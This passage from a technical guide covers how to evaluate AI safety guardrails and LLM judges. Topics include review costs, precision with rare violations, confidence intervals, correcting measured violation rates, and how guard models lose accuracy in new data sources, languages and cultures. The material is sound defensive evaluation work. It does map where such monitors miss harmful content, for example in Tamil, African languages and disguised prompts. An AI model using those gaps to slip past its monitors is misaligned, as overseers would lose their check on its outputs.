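The researchers, most of them at the company Zefr, tested seven LLMs on OpenAI's English moderation dataset and nine on a set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Each text test used about 900 items, including 150 that the LLM had misjudged.

With GPT-4o mini on text, the second model sent 148 items to reviewers. The best simple rule, based on the gap between the LLM's two most likely answers, sent 331. The paper reports an "expected cost" of $38 for the second model and $132 for the simple rule, compared with $127 for trusting the LLM every time. But the formula subtracts the value of every error that reviewers catch, so the $38 understates the actual cost. Working back from the paper's prices suggests that the second model caught about 100 of the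 150 errors and the simple rule about 103. Reviews and missed errors together would then cost about $123 with the second model and $219 with the simple rule.

The second model found almost as many errors with fewer than half the reviews, but it saved only about $4 compared with having no reviewers. The saving was small mostly because Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so a review is worth its cost only when the LLM has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. In safety work, an error may cost far more. If one missed error cost as much as ten reviews, the same decisions would cost the equivalent of about 650 reviews with the second model, 800 with the simple rule and 1,500 with no reviewers.

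On video, the second model reduced the reported cost for GPT-4o mini and several others, but not for Llama or either Qwen model. It also needs its own labels. The researchers trained it on about 3,500 text items and 800 video items, so a small team might reasonably start with the simple rule.

When people review more of the items a guard model is least confident about, the remaining automatic decisions contain a smaller share of errors. Na set aside the least confident half of the items, and the error rate on the other half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% overall. Few services could have people read half their traffic, though.

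### What rare violations do to precision

When violations are rare, a small change in the false positive rate matters more than almost anything else. For example, an application might produce 100,000 outputs, 1% of which violate the policy, and use a guardrail with 94% recall.

| | False positive rate of 0.2% | False positive rate of 3.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 940 | 940 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged | 198 | 3,861 |
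| Precision | 83% | 20% |

At the higher rate, four out of five blocked answers were fine. A test set in which half the outputs are violations would hide this problem, because the guardrail with the 3.9% rate would have a precision of 96% on it. The classifier that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned would have much lower precision than either column shows. At its default threshold, it has a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 15.3%, so only about 5% of the outputs it flagged in this application would be violations.

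Confirming a very low false positive rate takes a lot of acceptable items. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2%, a team would need to run about 1,500 of them through the guardrail without any wrong flags.

### How many violations a test needs

The number of violations in the test set limits how accurately a team can estimate recall, and adding acceptable items doesn't help. If a guardrail catches 45 of 50 violations, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The table shows how slowly that interval narrows as the number of violations grows. The last column assumes that the team samples outputs at random and that 1% of them violate the policy.

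| Violations caught | 95% interval for recall | Random outputs to label |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | 1,000 |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | 5,000 |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% | 20,000 |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% | 50,000 |

These are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples better than the textbook formula of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a guardrail caught all 50 violations, the textbook formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would give 93% to 100%.

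Most teams can't label 20,000 random outputs, so they will need the filtered and weighted samples described earlier. They then have to account for the weights when they calculate the interval.

Two guardrails are easier to compare if the team runs both on the same items, since only the items on which they disagree can show which is better. Suppose A catches 45 of 50 violations and B catches 42, with six caught only by A and three only by B. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time. The team shouldn't pay extra for A on that evidence.

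### Correcting a measured violation rate

Managers often want to know what share of an application's answers break the rules, and the share that the guardrail flags is a tempting answer. It is usually wrong, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If the team knows how often the guardrail makes each mistake, it can correct the figure. Specificity is the share of acceptable items that the guardrail allows, or 1 minus the false positive rate. The flagged share is then:

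flagged = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose the guardrail flags 5% of outputs, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The share of outputs that should be flagged is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.87, or about 2.3%, so more than half of the flags are false alarms.

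This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges, along with an interval that allows for uncertainty in recall and specificity. If the team ran the guardrail on 100,000 outputs, and measured its recall on 50 violations and its specificity on 1,000 acceptable items, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 1.0% to 3.5%. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in specificity, because when violations are rare, most of the outputs the guardrail could misjudge are acceptable. Testing it on 5,000 acceptable items would cut the width roughly in half, but testing it on more violations would hardly narrow the interval.

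The correction is unreliable when recall and specificity were measured on other data. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the share of violations changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can go badly wrong when those rates change. In a test with biology questions, recall plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 when Mistral Large judged one model's answers, but only 0.09 when it judged another's. Using the same error rates for both models could even make the worse one look better.

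The guardrail above has the same weakness. If its specificity fell from 97% to 95.5% after a change of main model, and the team kept using the old figure, they would estimate the true rate at 2.3% when it was actually about 0.6%. A team should measure sensitivity and specificity again whenever the main model, the policy or the users change.

A low flagged share doesn't show that violations are rare if the guardrail misses most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an LLM judge that monitored transaction agents, estimates that the judge caught about 20% of problem patterns. In one dataset, the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate of problems from that result.

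A team that already labels a random sample of current traffic can start from the reviewers' figure instead. Suppose reviewers mark 2.6% of the sample as violating, and the guardrail flags 5.4% of the sample but 5.0% of all traffic. This difference suggests that the sample contains slightly too many violations. A method called PPI++ adjusts for this by adding a fraction of the difference to the reviewers' figure, with the fraction chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a fraction of 0.4, the estimate is 2.6 + 0.4 × (5.0 − 5.4), or 2.4%. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed much better than the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates.

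### Designing a sound test

The team must not use the held-out set to make any decision, including setting the threshold, calibrating the guardrail, or choosing between two versions. When the team splits its labels, it should keep similar items on the same side, such as five copies of the same complaint from one user. Testing on traffic from after the tuning period is better still, since that is closer to how the guardrail will be used.

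Test data can be more or less separate from the data used to build a guardrail. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained safety classifiers on difficult prompts from WildGuard's data, used two other datasets to choose the best versions, and tested those versions on five benchmarks. This is more careful than tuning on the test items, but only two of the five benchmarks come from entirely new sources. Two others are different parts of the datasets used to choose the versions, and the fifth is WildGuard's own test set.

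One overall figure can hide a serious failure. Suppose the 45 violations caught out of 50 were 40 of the 41 spam messages and 5 of the 9 embassy referrals. The guardrail catches nearly all the spam but may miss almost half of the dangerous referrals. With only nine referrals, the interval for their recall is 27% to 81%, so the team can't yet say how bad the problem is, but it knows to collect more referrals next. False positives need the same breakdown by group. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of all acceptable messages might block 8% of those that mention asylum.

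Testing a judge, like testing a prompt edit, takes several runs on the same items. When Na had a reasoning guard model judge items repeatedly, two runs gave different verdicts on 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of those with images. The team should report the average, the spread, and the number of items whose verdict changed. Repeated runs do not narrow the interval in the table above, because five runs on 50 violations still cover only 50 violations. Rewording some of the items is also a useful test, since *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' scores can shift when a text's wording changes but its meaning does not, and that smaller models are less consistent.

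Finally, as in the Alt-Test, the result needs to be compared with agreement between people. For part of their work, Ferrao and colleagues used an LLM to judge whether a description of a user's intent was faithful. It agreed with an expert on 74% of 100 items, while a second person agreed with the expert on only 80%. The LLM was therefore close to human performance on a difficult task, and with 100 items the six-point gap could be chance. If two reviewers agree on 80% of a team's items, a guardrail that matches one reviewer's labels 95% of the time has probably learned that reviewer's habits.

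Published labels can also be unreliable. Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel 1,275 of the hardest WildGuard prompts, and the new labels matched the originals for only 72%. They deliberately chose borderline prompts, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably much higher. But borderline prompts often determine which of two good guardrails ranks higher on a leaderboard.

### Good benchmark scores, worse results on new data

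Several recent studies have found that guard models do much worse on data from new sources. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* fine-tuned guard models on items from seven datasets, then tested them on other items from those seven and on two datasets not used in fine-tuning, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data.

| Fine-tuned model | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources |
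|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 88.2 | 84.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.4 | 46.4 | 89.2 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 81.5 |

The four models scored almost the same on familiar sources, but their scores on new sources were spread across nearly 30 points. A team that chose a model by its score on familiar sources would have picked one of the two worst on new ones. All the items were labeled under the same policy, so policy differences are unlikely to explain the drop. Part of it may come from the mix of items, because F1 falls when violations are rarer, even if the guardrail's error rates stay the same. That would also help explain why accuracy fell much less.

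*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a similar pattern using 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B was 57.2 points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones, while Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was only 6.5 points less accurate. The new prompts hid their harmful purpose better, so some of the drop reflects harder prompts.

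Another possible cause is contamination, where a model has seen the test items in training. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that some base models, which developers fine-tune for particular jobs, could reproduce complete questions and answers from public benchmarks. Removing credit for the leaked items lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. The study was not about guardrails, but most guard models start from a base model and could inherit the problem.

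Public benchmarks are still useful for ruling out weak candidates, but the final choice should depend on a private test set from the team's own application, which nobody should post online or paste into a service that may train on it. Each time the team looks at the guardrail's errors on this set and fixes them, those items become tuning data, so the team needs fresh ones for the next test.

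## Whether guardrails work in other languages

A guardrail can work well in one language and hardly at all in another. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) translated 1,341 Singlish texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and ran 13 guardrails on all four versions. WildGuard, which was trained on English data, had an F1 of 78.9 on the Singlish originals, 68.8 in Chinese, 39.0 in Malay and 2.3 in Tamil. Qwen3Guard, a multilingual guard model, stayed between 79 and 85 in all four.

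### Four languages to keep apart

People call a guardrail "multilingual" without saying which language they mean. Four can change separately:

| Language of | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | A refugee asks about an appeal in Farsi | The input filter misses a violation that it would catch in English |
| The response | The bot answers in Farsi, or switches to English | The output filter misses dangerous advice |
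| The policy | The judge reads the rules in English or in a Farsi translation | The same answer gets a different verdict |
| The labels | Reviewers labelled only English answers | The classifier never learns from a Farsi violation, and the test never shows that it misses them |

The policy's language matters only for guardrails that take a policy as input. A filter may handle each language alone but fail on code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one message.

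Most tests change several of these at once. For instance, when MHRE changed the language of the question, the language of the answer changed too. OpenAI's multilingual scores for gpt-oss-safeguard measure its chat answers, not its verdicts, so they don't show how well it works as a guardrail in other languages.

### Why some accuracy carries over

A model trained on many languages tends to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, even across languages. If reviewers label only English threats, a classifier trained on those labels may still flag a Malay threat whose embedding is close to those of the English threats.

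In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a guardrail on this principle using XLM-R, a model already trained on text in 100 languages. XLM-R tends to represent related languages, and languages with a shared script, similarly. Transfer weakens when the model was trained on little text in a language, or when it splits the language's words into many small fragments. Bansal and Mishra attribute their Icelandic results to fragmentation. The larger version of their classifier had an average F1 of 82.6 in Icelandic, the lowest of the 11 low-resource languages they tested, and 86.3 in English.

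Placing translations close together in an embedding space doesn't guarantee good transfer, though. BGE-M3, an open embedding model, places Malay sentences nearer to their English equivalents than OpenAI's embedding model does. But when Tan and colleagues trained the same small network on each model's embeddings, F1 in Malay was 60.6 with BGE-M3 and 78.4 with OpenAI's model. The embeddings also have to preserve the differences between violating and acceptable text.

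Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to see where transfer breaks. They averaged a model's internal numbers for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result is a direction that separates harmful from safe prompts in English. They did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then calculated how much of the English direction each language kept:

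share kept = (English direction · other direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction)

The dots stand for the dot product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose harmful English prompts shift a model's numbers by (10, 0) and harmful Hausa prompts shift them by (0.1, 8). The share kept is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. The model still separates harmful from safe prompts in Hausa, but almost entirely along a direction that an English-trained check would not measure.

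In the main results, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Oppong and colleagues measured how chat models represent harm and did not test separate guardrails. But many guardrails start from models of this size, so English labels alone may leave them with the same problem.

### Translating the policy into Farsi

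*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes Mozilla.ai's test of whether the language of a guardrail's policy affects its verdict. The test used 30 English questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, and 30 human-checked Farsi translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small each answered all 60 questions, giving 180 answers. Each of three guardrails then judged every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with the same policy in Farsi.

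FlowJudge scored answers from 1 to 5 and Glider from 0 to 4, with higher scores for safer answers. The third guardrail, GPT-5-nano, only marked each answer as pass or fail. A fluent Farsi speaker who co-wrote the post scored each answer once as the human baseline.

| Answers | Reviewer (1–5) | FlowJudge, English policy | FlowJudge, Farsi policy | Reviewer (0–4) | Glider, English policy | Glider, Farsi policy |
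|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.96 | 3.62 | 2.62 | 2.00 |
| Gemini, Farsi | 4.31 | 4.72 | 4.68 | 3.55 | 2.00 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o, English | 3.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 | 3.06 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o, Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 | 4.63 | 2.93 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| Mistral, English | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.86 | 3.30 | 2.46 | 1.26 |
| Mistral, Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 | 4.82 | 2.36 | 2.06 | 1.68 |

FlowJudge was more lenient than the reviewer, and Glider was stricter. Mozilla.ai's summary puts Glider's scores about 1.0 to 1.5 points below the reviewer's, but the averages in its table range from 0.49 to 1.79 points below. The summary also says that Glider always gave higher scores with the English policy, but it did not for GPT-4o's Farsi answers.

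The reviewer rated every model's Farsi answers worse than its English ones, but FlowJudge, using the English policy, rated the Farsi answers from GPT-4o and Mistral better. A team that relied on FlowJudge to check whether these two models gave Farsi speakers worse answers would have wrongly concluded that they gave them better ones.

Mozilla.ai also counted how often translating the policy changed the result for the same answer. For FlowJudge and Glider, it counted only changes of two points or more.

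| Guardrail | Gemini's 60 answers | GPT-4o's 60 answers | Mistral's 60 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Glider | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| GPT-5-nano (average of three runs) | 6 | 8 | 13 |

The rates are 0–3% for FlowJudge, 36–53% for Glider and 10–21% for GPT-5-nano. FlowJudge's low rate is weak evidence of consistency, because a guardrail that gave every answer a 5 would never change its score. GPT-5-nano's rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because any change between pass and fail counted for that model.

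As a guardrail, GPT-5-nano failed 11 of Mistral's 30 English answers with the English policy, but only 3 with the Farsi one. The reviewer passed all 30, but under a lenient standard that allowed up to three violations per answer. Across all three models' English answers, GPT-5-nano failed 18 of 90 with the English policy and 7 with the Farsi one. Across their Farsi answers, it failed 11 with the English policy and 13 with the Farsi one. Translating the policy therefore reduced the number of English answers that failed but slightly increased the number of Farsi answers that did.

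The guardrails' written reasons also contained errors. Using the Farsi policy, Glider criticised an answer for terms the answer did not contain, and one guardrail assumed that a user was Syrian with no basis in the question. In a Farsi question about a Croatian law on unlocking phones, the user mentioned buying a new phone and making new accounts. GPT-5-nano failed the answer partly for describing these ideas, apparently confusing the user's message with the bot's reply.

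Mozilla.ai's test is small, with only one reviewer. FlowJudge and Glider judged each answer only once per policy, so some of the changes in their scores may be random. Running GPT-5-nano three times reduces that problem, but Mozilla.ai doesn't report how often the model's verdict changed between runs with the *same* policy. The reviewer's two sets of scores are also hard to reconcile. Moving from a 1–5 scale to a 0–4 scale should lower each average by exactly one point, but the average for Gemini's Farsi answers fell by 0.76, from 4.31 to 3.55. Still, random variation would have to be very large to explain a change of two or more points in over a third of Glider's scores.

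*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 15 models on conversations in English and 10 African languages, and also varied the policy's language. The table shows F1 for six of the guardrails.

| Guardrail | Conversation and policy in English | Conversation in an African language, policy in English | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
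| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

When the conversation was already in an African language, translating the policy too lowered F1 for 11 of the 15 models. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's F1 fell by almost 30 points, while DynaGuard's rose by nearly eight.

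Bad translation may explain part of the loss. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and it translated conversations much better than policies. In Igbo, the average quality score was 92 out of 100 for conversations and 43 for policies. Abdullahi and colleagues kept only pairs in which both parts scored above 70. Native speakers of four of the languages helped set that cut-off by checking 20 pairs each, and the researchers applied it unchanged to the other six languages.

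A sensible default is to give the judge the policy in English and give a translation to any reviewers who need one. The team should still test the judge with both versions on its own labelled answers, since DynaGuard shows that the default can be wrong.

### LionGuard 2 in Chinese, Malay and Tamil

LionGuard 2 is a good test of transfer because its training data contained no texts written wholly in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. The data included words from these languages only where Singaporeans had mixed them into Singlish comments.

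| Test | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| RabakBench, F1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| Cases written by native speakers, weighted F1 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 41.1 |

Tan and colleagues report a score of 87.8 on RabakBench, the translated test set that Chua and colleagues built, but they label it Chinese in one table and Malay in another. It is almost certainly the Chinese score. Llama Guard 4 scores 54.6 and 65.2 in the two disputed columns, close to the 54.2 in Chinese and 65.9 in Malay that Chua and colleagues report for it.

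These F1 scores are less impressive than they look. About 77% of RabakBench's texts are unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87. LionGuard 2 also had an advantage over the other guardrails, because the same three LLMs labelled both its training data and the benchmark, under the same policy.

The 391 cases that native speakers wrote are better evidence. They include harmless requests with alarming words and violations with altered spelling. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe cases, weighted by the number of each, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score only 76 in Chinese and Malay. LionGuard 2 scored higher than that in both languages, so its performance does seem to transfer to them.

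LionGuard 2 was right on 41% of the 108 Tamil cases. Flagging every case as unsafe would have been right 67% of the time, because 72 of them were unsafe, so Tan and colleagues are generous in calling the result "moderate". The people who wrote the cases were trying to fool the guardrail, and ordinary Tamil messages may be easier to classify. Even so, a Tamil-speaking community should not rely on LionGuard 2 without another check.

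The obvious way to improve Tamil is to translate the training data. Tan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini and tested the results on RabakBench's Tamil texts:

| Training data | F1 in Tamil |
|---|---|
| Final mix of Singlish (85%) and English (15%) | 66.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 |
| Singlish plus Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1 |
| Tamil translations only | 21.2 |

Adding translations more than halved the score, and Tamil scores also fell on two other test sets. After reading some of the translations, the team suspected that GPT-4o mini had softened insults or misunderstood them. If a comment is no longer insulting after translation but is still labeled "unsafe", the classifier learns to flag harmless Tamil. A person who reads Tamil could have caught such errors by checking a sample before training.

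### How people checked RabakBench's translations

Chua and colleagues needed translations that kept the rudeness of the originals, which ordinary translation software often removes. They began with workshops, in which language professionals based in Singapore produced 20 reference translations per language in three rounds:

1. Each person read three machine translations of a Singlish sentence and chose the best, or wrote a new one.
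2. They compared the leading machine translations with the ones people had written, and picked up to two.
3. They chose a single winner.

People often rejected the machine translations. Only 2 of the 20 winning Malay translations came from a model, compared with 9 in each of the other languages. The Malay speakers had replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones to keep the casual tone.

GPT-4o mini then translated the full set, with up to 20 of the reference translations in its prompt as examples. The researchers had people rate 200 of its translations per language, along with the 20 reference translations, from 1 to 5.

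| Language | Raters | Machine translations | Reference translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 2 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 2 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

The Chinese and Malay translations came close to the human standard, but the Tamil ones did not. Even the Tamil references got a mediocre rating, perhaps because two strict raters pulled the average down. Singlish also borrows slang from Hokkien and Malay that has no direct Tamil equivalent.

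The researchers gave each translation the safety label of its Singlish original and did not have people label it again. If a Tamil translation lost the original's insult, RabakBench would still count a guardrail as wrong for allowing the translation. Such errors could explain part of the low Tamil scores, but not WildGuard's score of 2.3, because Qwen3Guard scored 83.3 on the same texts.

Some of the original labels are doubtful too. Chua and colleagues cite "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) as a common expression of frustration that guardrails wrongly treat as self-harm. But their prompt for the LLM labellers lists a similar remark about failing exams as an example of suicidal thinking. Fluent speakers need to settle such cases in the policy before anyone translates the labels into three more languages.

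### Comparing the remedies

**Translated and adapted data.** *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) turned NVIDIA's second Aegis dataset into 386,661 training and test samples in nine languages, including English, without new human labels. One LLM picked out the texts tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them in English for each target culture, changing details such as names, festivals and foods. Google Translate then translated everything.

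For the final model, a filter translated each text back into English and kept it only if a guard model gave it the same safety label as the original. This removes translations that turned a threat into a harmless remark, but it doesn't check whether the Thai sounds like something a Thai speaker would write.

Joshi and colleagues trained a model at each stage and averaged its F1 over eight sets of prompts or responses:

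| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English only (an earlier NVIDIA model) | 64.2 |
| Translations | 81.7 |
| Translations with cultural adaptation | 82.8 |
| The same, plus synthetic jailbreaks | 83.1 |
| The same, plus stricter quality filtering | 84.2 |

Translation accounts for most of the improvement. Cultural adaptation added only 1.1 points, most of it from two of the eight test sets. It added less than one point on CultureGuard's own test set, which the researchers had adapted in the same way.

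Translated training data helped in Joshi and colleagues' work but hurt LionGuard 2. This may be because Joshi and colleagues translated mostly standard English into widely used languages, whereas Tan and colleagues translated Singlish slang into Tamil and Malay. Differences in the translators, filters and classifiers may also have contributed. Neither paper isolates the cause, so a team should test whether translated training data helps its own guardrail.

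**Training on representative languages.** To avoid translating their training data into every language, Bansal and Mishra sorted 100 languages into eight clusters by their positions in XLM-R and picked one or two widely used languages from each. They translated 30,000 English training samples into these languages and trained on 13 languages, including English.

Classifiers trained on Hindi did about as well in two related languages as classifiers trained directly on those languages. In Assamese, direct training gave an average F1 of 84.7 and transfer from Hindi gave 83.9. In Sindhi, direct training gave 85.6 and transfer gave 86.1. However, the Assamese and Sindhi training data was machine-translated, so these results don't show that transfer can match training on labels from native speakers. Most of the non-English tests were also machine-translated.

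Three of the six test sets (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful requests, so they can't be used to measure false positives. The larger CREST model's F1 was only 56.8 on a set of conversations that people had collected for cultural safety research.

Adding training languages seems to help less after the first few. In Joshi and colleagues' tests on 17 languages, F1 for prompts rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, but only to 85.3 with twelve. They conclude that their nine-language model can support more than 20 languages. However, Abdullahi and colleagues found that the same model scored 17 points lower when the conversations were in African languages instead of English, which suggests a limit to that claim.

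PolyGuard was trained on about 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, combining real multilingual conversations with machine translations that people had checked. In Joshi and colleagues' comparison, PolyGuard's average F1 was 83.1, about a point below the final CultureGuard model. Model size also affects performance. On RabakBench, the smallest version of PolyGuard, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged only 51.6 across the four languages.

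Qwen3Guard had the best average score on RabakBench, 82.3. Chua and colleagues counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, which raises the score on a test where most texts are unsafe. In the African languages, its F1 was 30.3 with an English policy, so a strong result in Tamil is little evidence that a guardrail works in Hausa.

Some of these models also work on code-mixed prompts, which combine languages. On a set of harmful code-mixed prompts, Bansal and Mishra report an F1 of 92.5 for their larger model and 90.6 for the 2.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3. Yang, Dan and colleagues (*MrGuard*, 2025) used synthetic multilingual data to train a guardrail that writes out its reasoning, and found that it also kept its accuracy on code-mixed prompts.

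**Labels from native speakers** are the most expensive remedy, and none of these studies compares the same classifier trained on native labels and on translated ones. The case for using native speakers' labels in *tests* is much stronger, because native speakers exposed LionGuard 2's weakness in Tamil far more clearly than the translated benchmark did.

For a small team, the best plan is probably to start with an existing multilingual guardrail and have native speakers spend their time on a held-out set of real messages in each language. If the guardrail fails on this set, the team can add translated training data and use the set to compare versions, but it will then need new messages for the final test. The team could also translate users' messages into English before checking them. CREST's F1 on a set of messages in Indian languages rose from 81.8 to 84.9 when the researchers gave it English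 translations. But if a translation softens a threat, the guardrail may miss it.

### Is English always the safest language?

Most of this work treats English as the standard and assumes that performance is worse in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption on chat models. Despite its title, it measures how often the models themselves refuse harmful requests and does not test separate guardrails.

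The study used MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of 10 languages, and collected 1.9 million responses from models made by five companies. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe. Its verdicts agreed with those of two human evaluators on at least 93% of a sample of 300.

Of the 61 configurations tested, 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses to English prompts were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of responses to Bengali prompts.

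A model might seem safer in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's safe responses for this and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of them. Correcting for it changed the results by less than one percentage point. They also repeated the study with XSafety, another set of prompts, and again 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53.

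A configuration is one model at one randomness setting, and the 61 configurations came from only 16 models, so the 22 include some models more than once. DeepSeek's overall rate of unsafe responses was also only about 3%, so its differences between languages must be small in absolute terms. The result is strong enough to reject the claim that English is always the safest language, but it doesn't show that English is usually the most dangerous. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

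*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) suggests that the gap between languages has nearly closed for the most advanced chat models. It reports a test of 13 models from 2025 and 2026 on the MultiJail prompts. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe responses in low-resource languages was within one percentage point of the rate in high-resource languages.

MultiJail has translation problems that could distort both studies. Native speakers rated 945 of its translations for Zhang and colleagues and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", which is harmless to answer. Across the whole set, translation quality explained only about 1% of the prompt-specific differences between languages, but severe errors probably caused some of the most extreme cases.

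A guardrail's precision in each language depends partly on how often the main model violates the policy in that language. Suppose 2% of a bot's English answers and 1% of its Bengali answers violate the policy, and the guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% in both languages. Its precision would be 48% in English and 31% in Bengali. A team that compared only precision would conclude that the guardrail was worse at telling safe answers from unsafe ones in Bengali, when it is equally good in both languages. The team should also compare recall and false positive rates, using labelled answers from each language, and keep testing in English.

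## Whether guardrails work in other cultures, domains and policies

A guardrail can handle a language well and still misjudge what people in a particular place mean. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of the Mandarin word 媳婦, which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. It adds that prompts about same-sex marriage, which Taiwan legalised in 2019, may need different labels in Taiwan and Singapore. A label records what reviewers in one place decided under one policy, so it can be wrong elsewhere even if the translation is perfect.

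### Separating language from local knowledge

*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and concludes that a model's language coverage and its cultural competence often diverge. Most tests can't separate the two because they change the language and the content at the same time.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) avoids this problem by pairing every item in a Southeast Asian language with an English version. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100, for Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts.

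| Prompts | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| General safety topics | 93.9 | 90.4 |
| Local topics, with safe and unsafe prompts by native speakers | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Requests for content that promotes locally unacceptable behaviour | 56.7 | 47.4 |

This model's score fell by 2 to 9 points when the language changed, and by 37 points in English alone when the prompts changed from general topics to local taboos. Part of the 37-point drop comes from the mix of labels. The researchers labelled a prompt "sensitive" when the four annotators had no clear majority, and they counted sensitive prompts as safe. The taboo set has more of these prompts, and this measure tends to fall when violations are rarer. Llama Guard also did well on the other local prompts, so a local subject isn't necessarily difficult. The harder cases are probably requests that are harmful only because of a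 local rule or custom.

Even local reviewers may not agree on that rule. According to Tasawong and colleagues, insulting Thailand's royal family has legal consequences, but criticising it is not illegal. Annotators disagreed about whether criticism was safe. Recruiting Thai reviewers would therefore bring the question to the team's attention, but the team would still need to write a rule to settle it.

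### TWGuard, a guardrail for Taiwan

Chu, Wang and Huang of Chunghwa Telecom's research laboratories built TWGuard by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 8B on Taiwanese prompts from two public collections. One contains conversations with an experimental Taiwanese chatbot, which yielded 21,012 unique prompts. The other has about 75,000 posts from the Gossiping board of PTT, a large Taiwanese discussion site. The researchers used the post titles as prompts and ignored the replies.

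The researchers used toxicity and safety scores from Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation model to choose 2,939 of the prompts for people to label. At least two annotators labelled each one and settled disagreements by discussion. They marked a prompt unsafe only if a filter should block it, and left merely controversial prompts for the main model to handle.

| Source | Sent to annotators | Unsafe | Safe | Excluded as unsure or outside the criteria |
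|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 930 | 48 | 882 | 0 |
| PTT | 2,009 | 621 | 968 | 420 |

The researchers added 633 synthetic prompts to these 669 unsafe ones, and annotators had confirmed that the synthetic prompts were unsafe too. With 16,832 safe prompts, the dataset had 18,134 prompts in total. The researchers used 16,267 for training and tested on 665 others, of which 133 were unsafe.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
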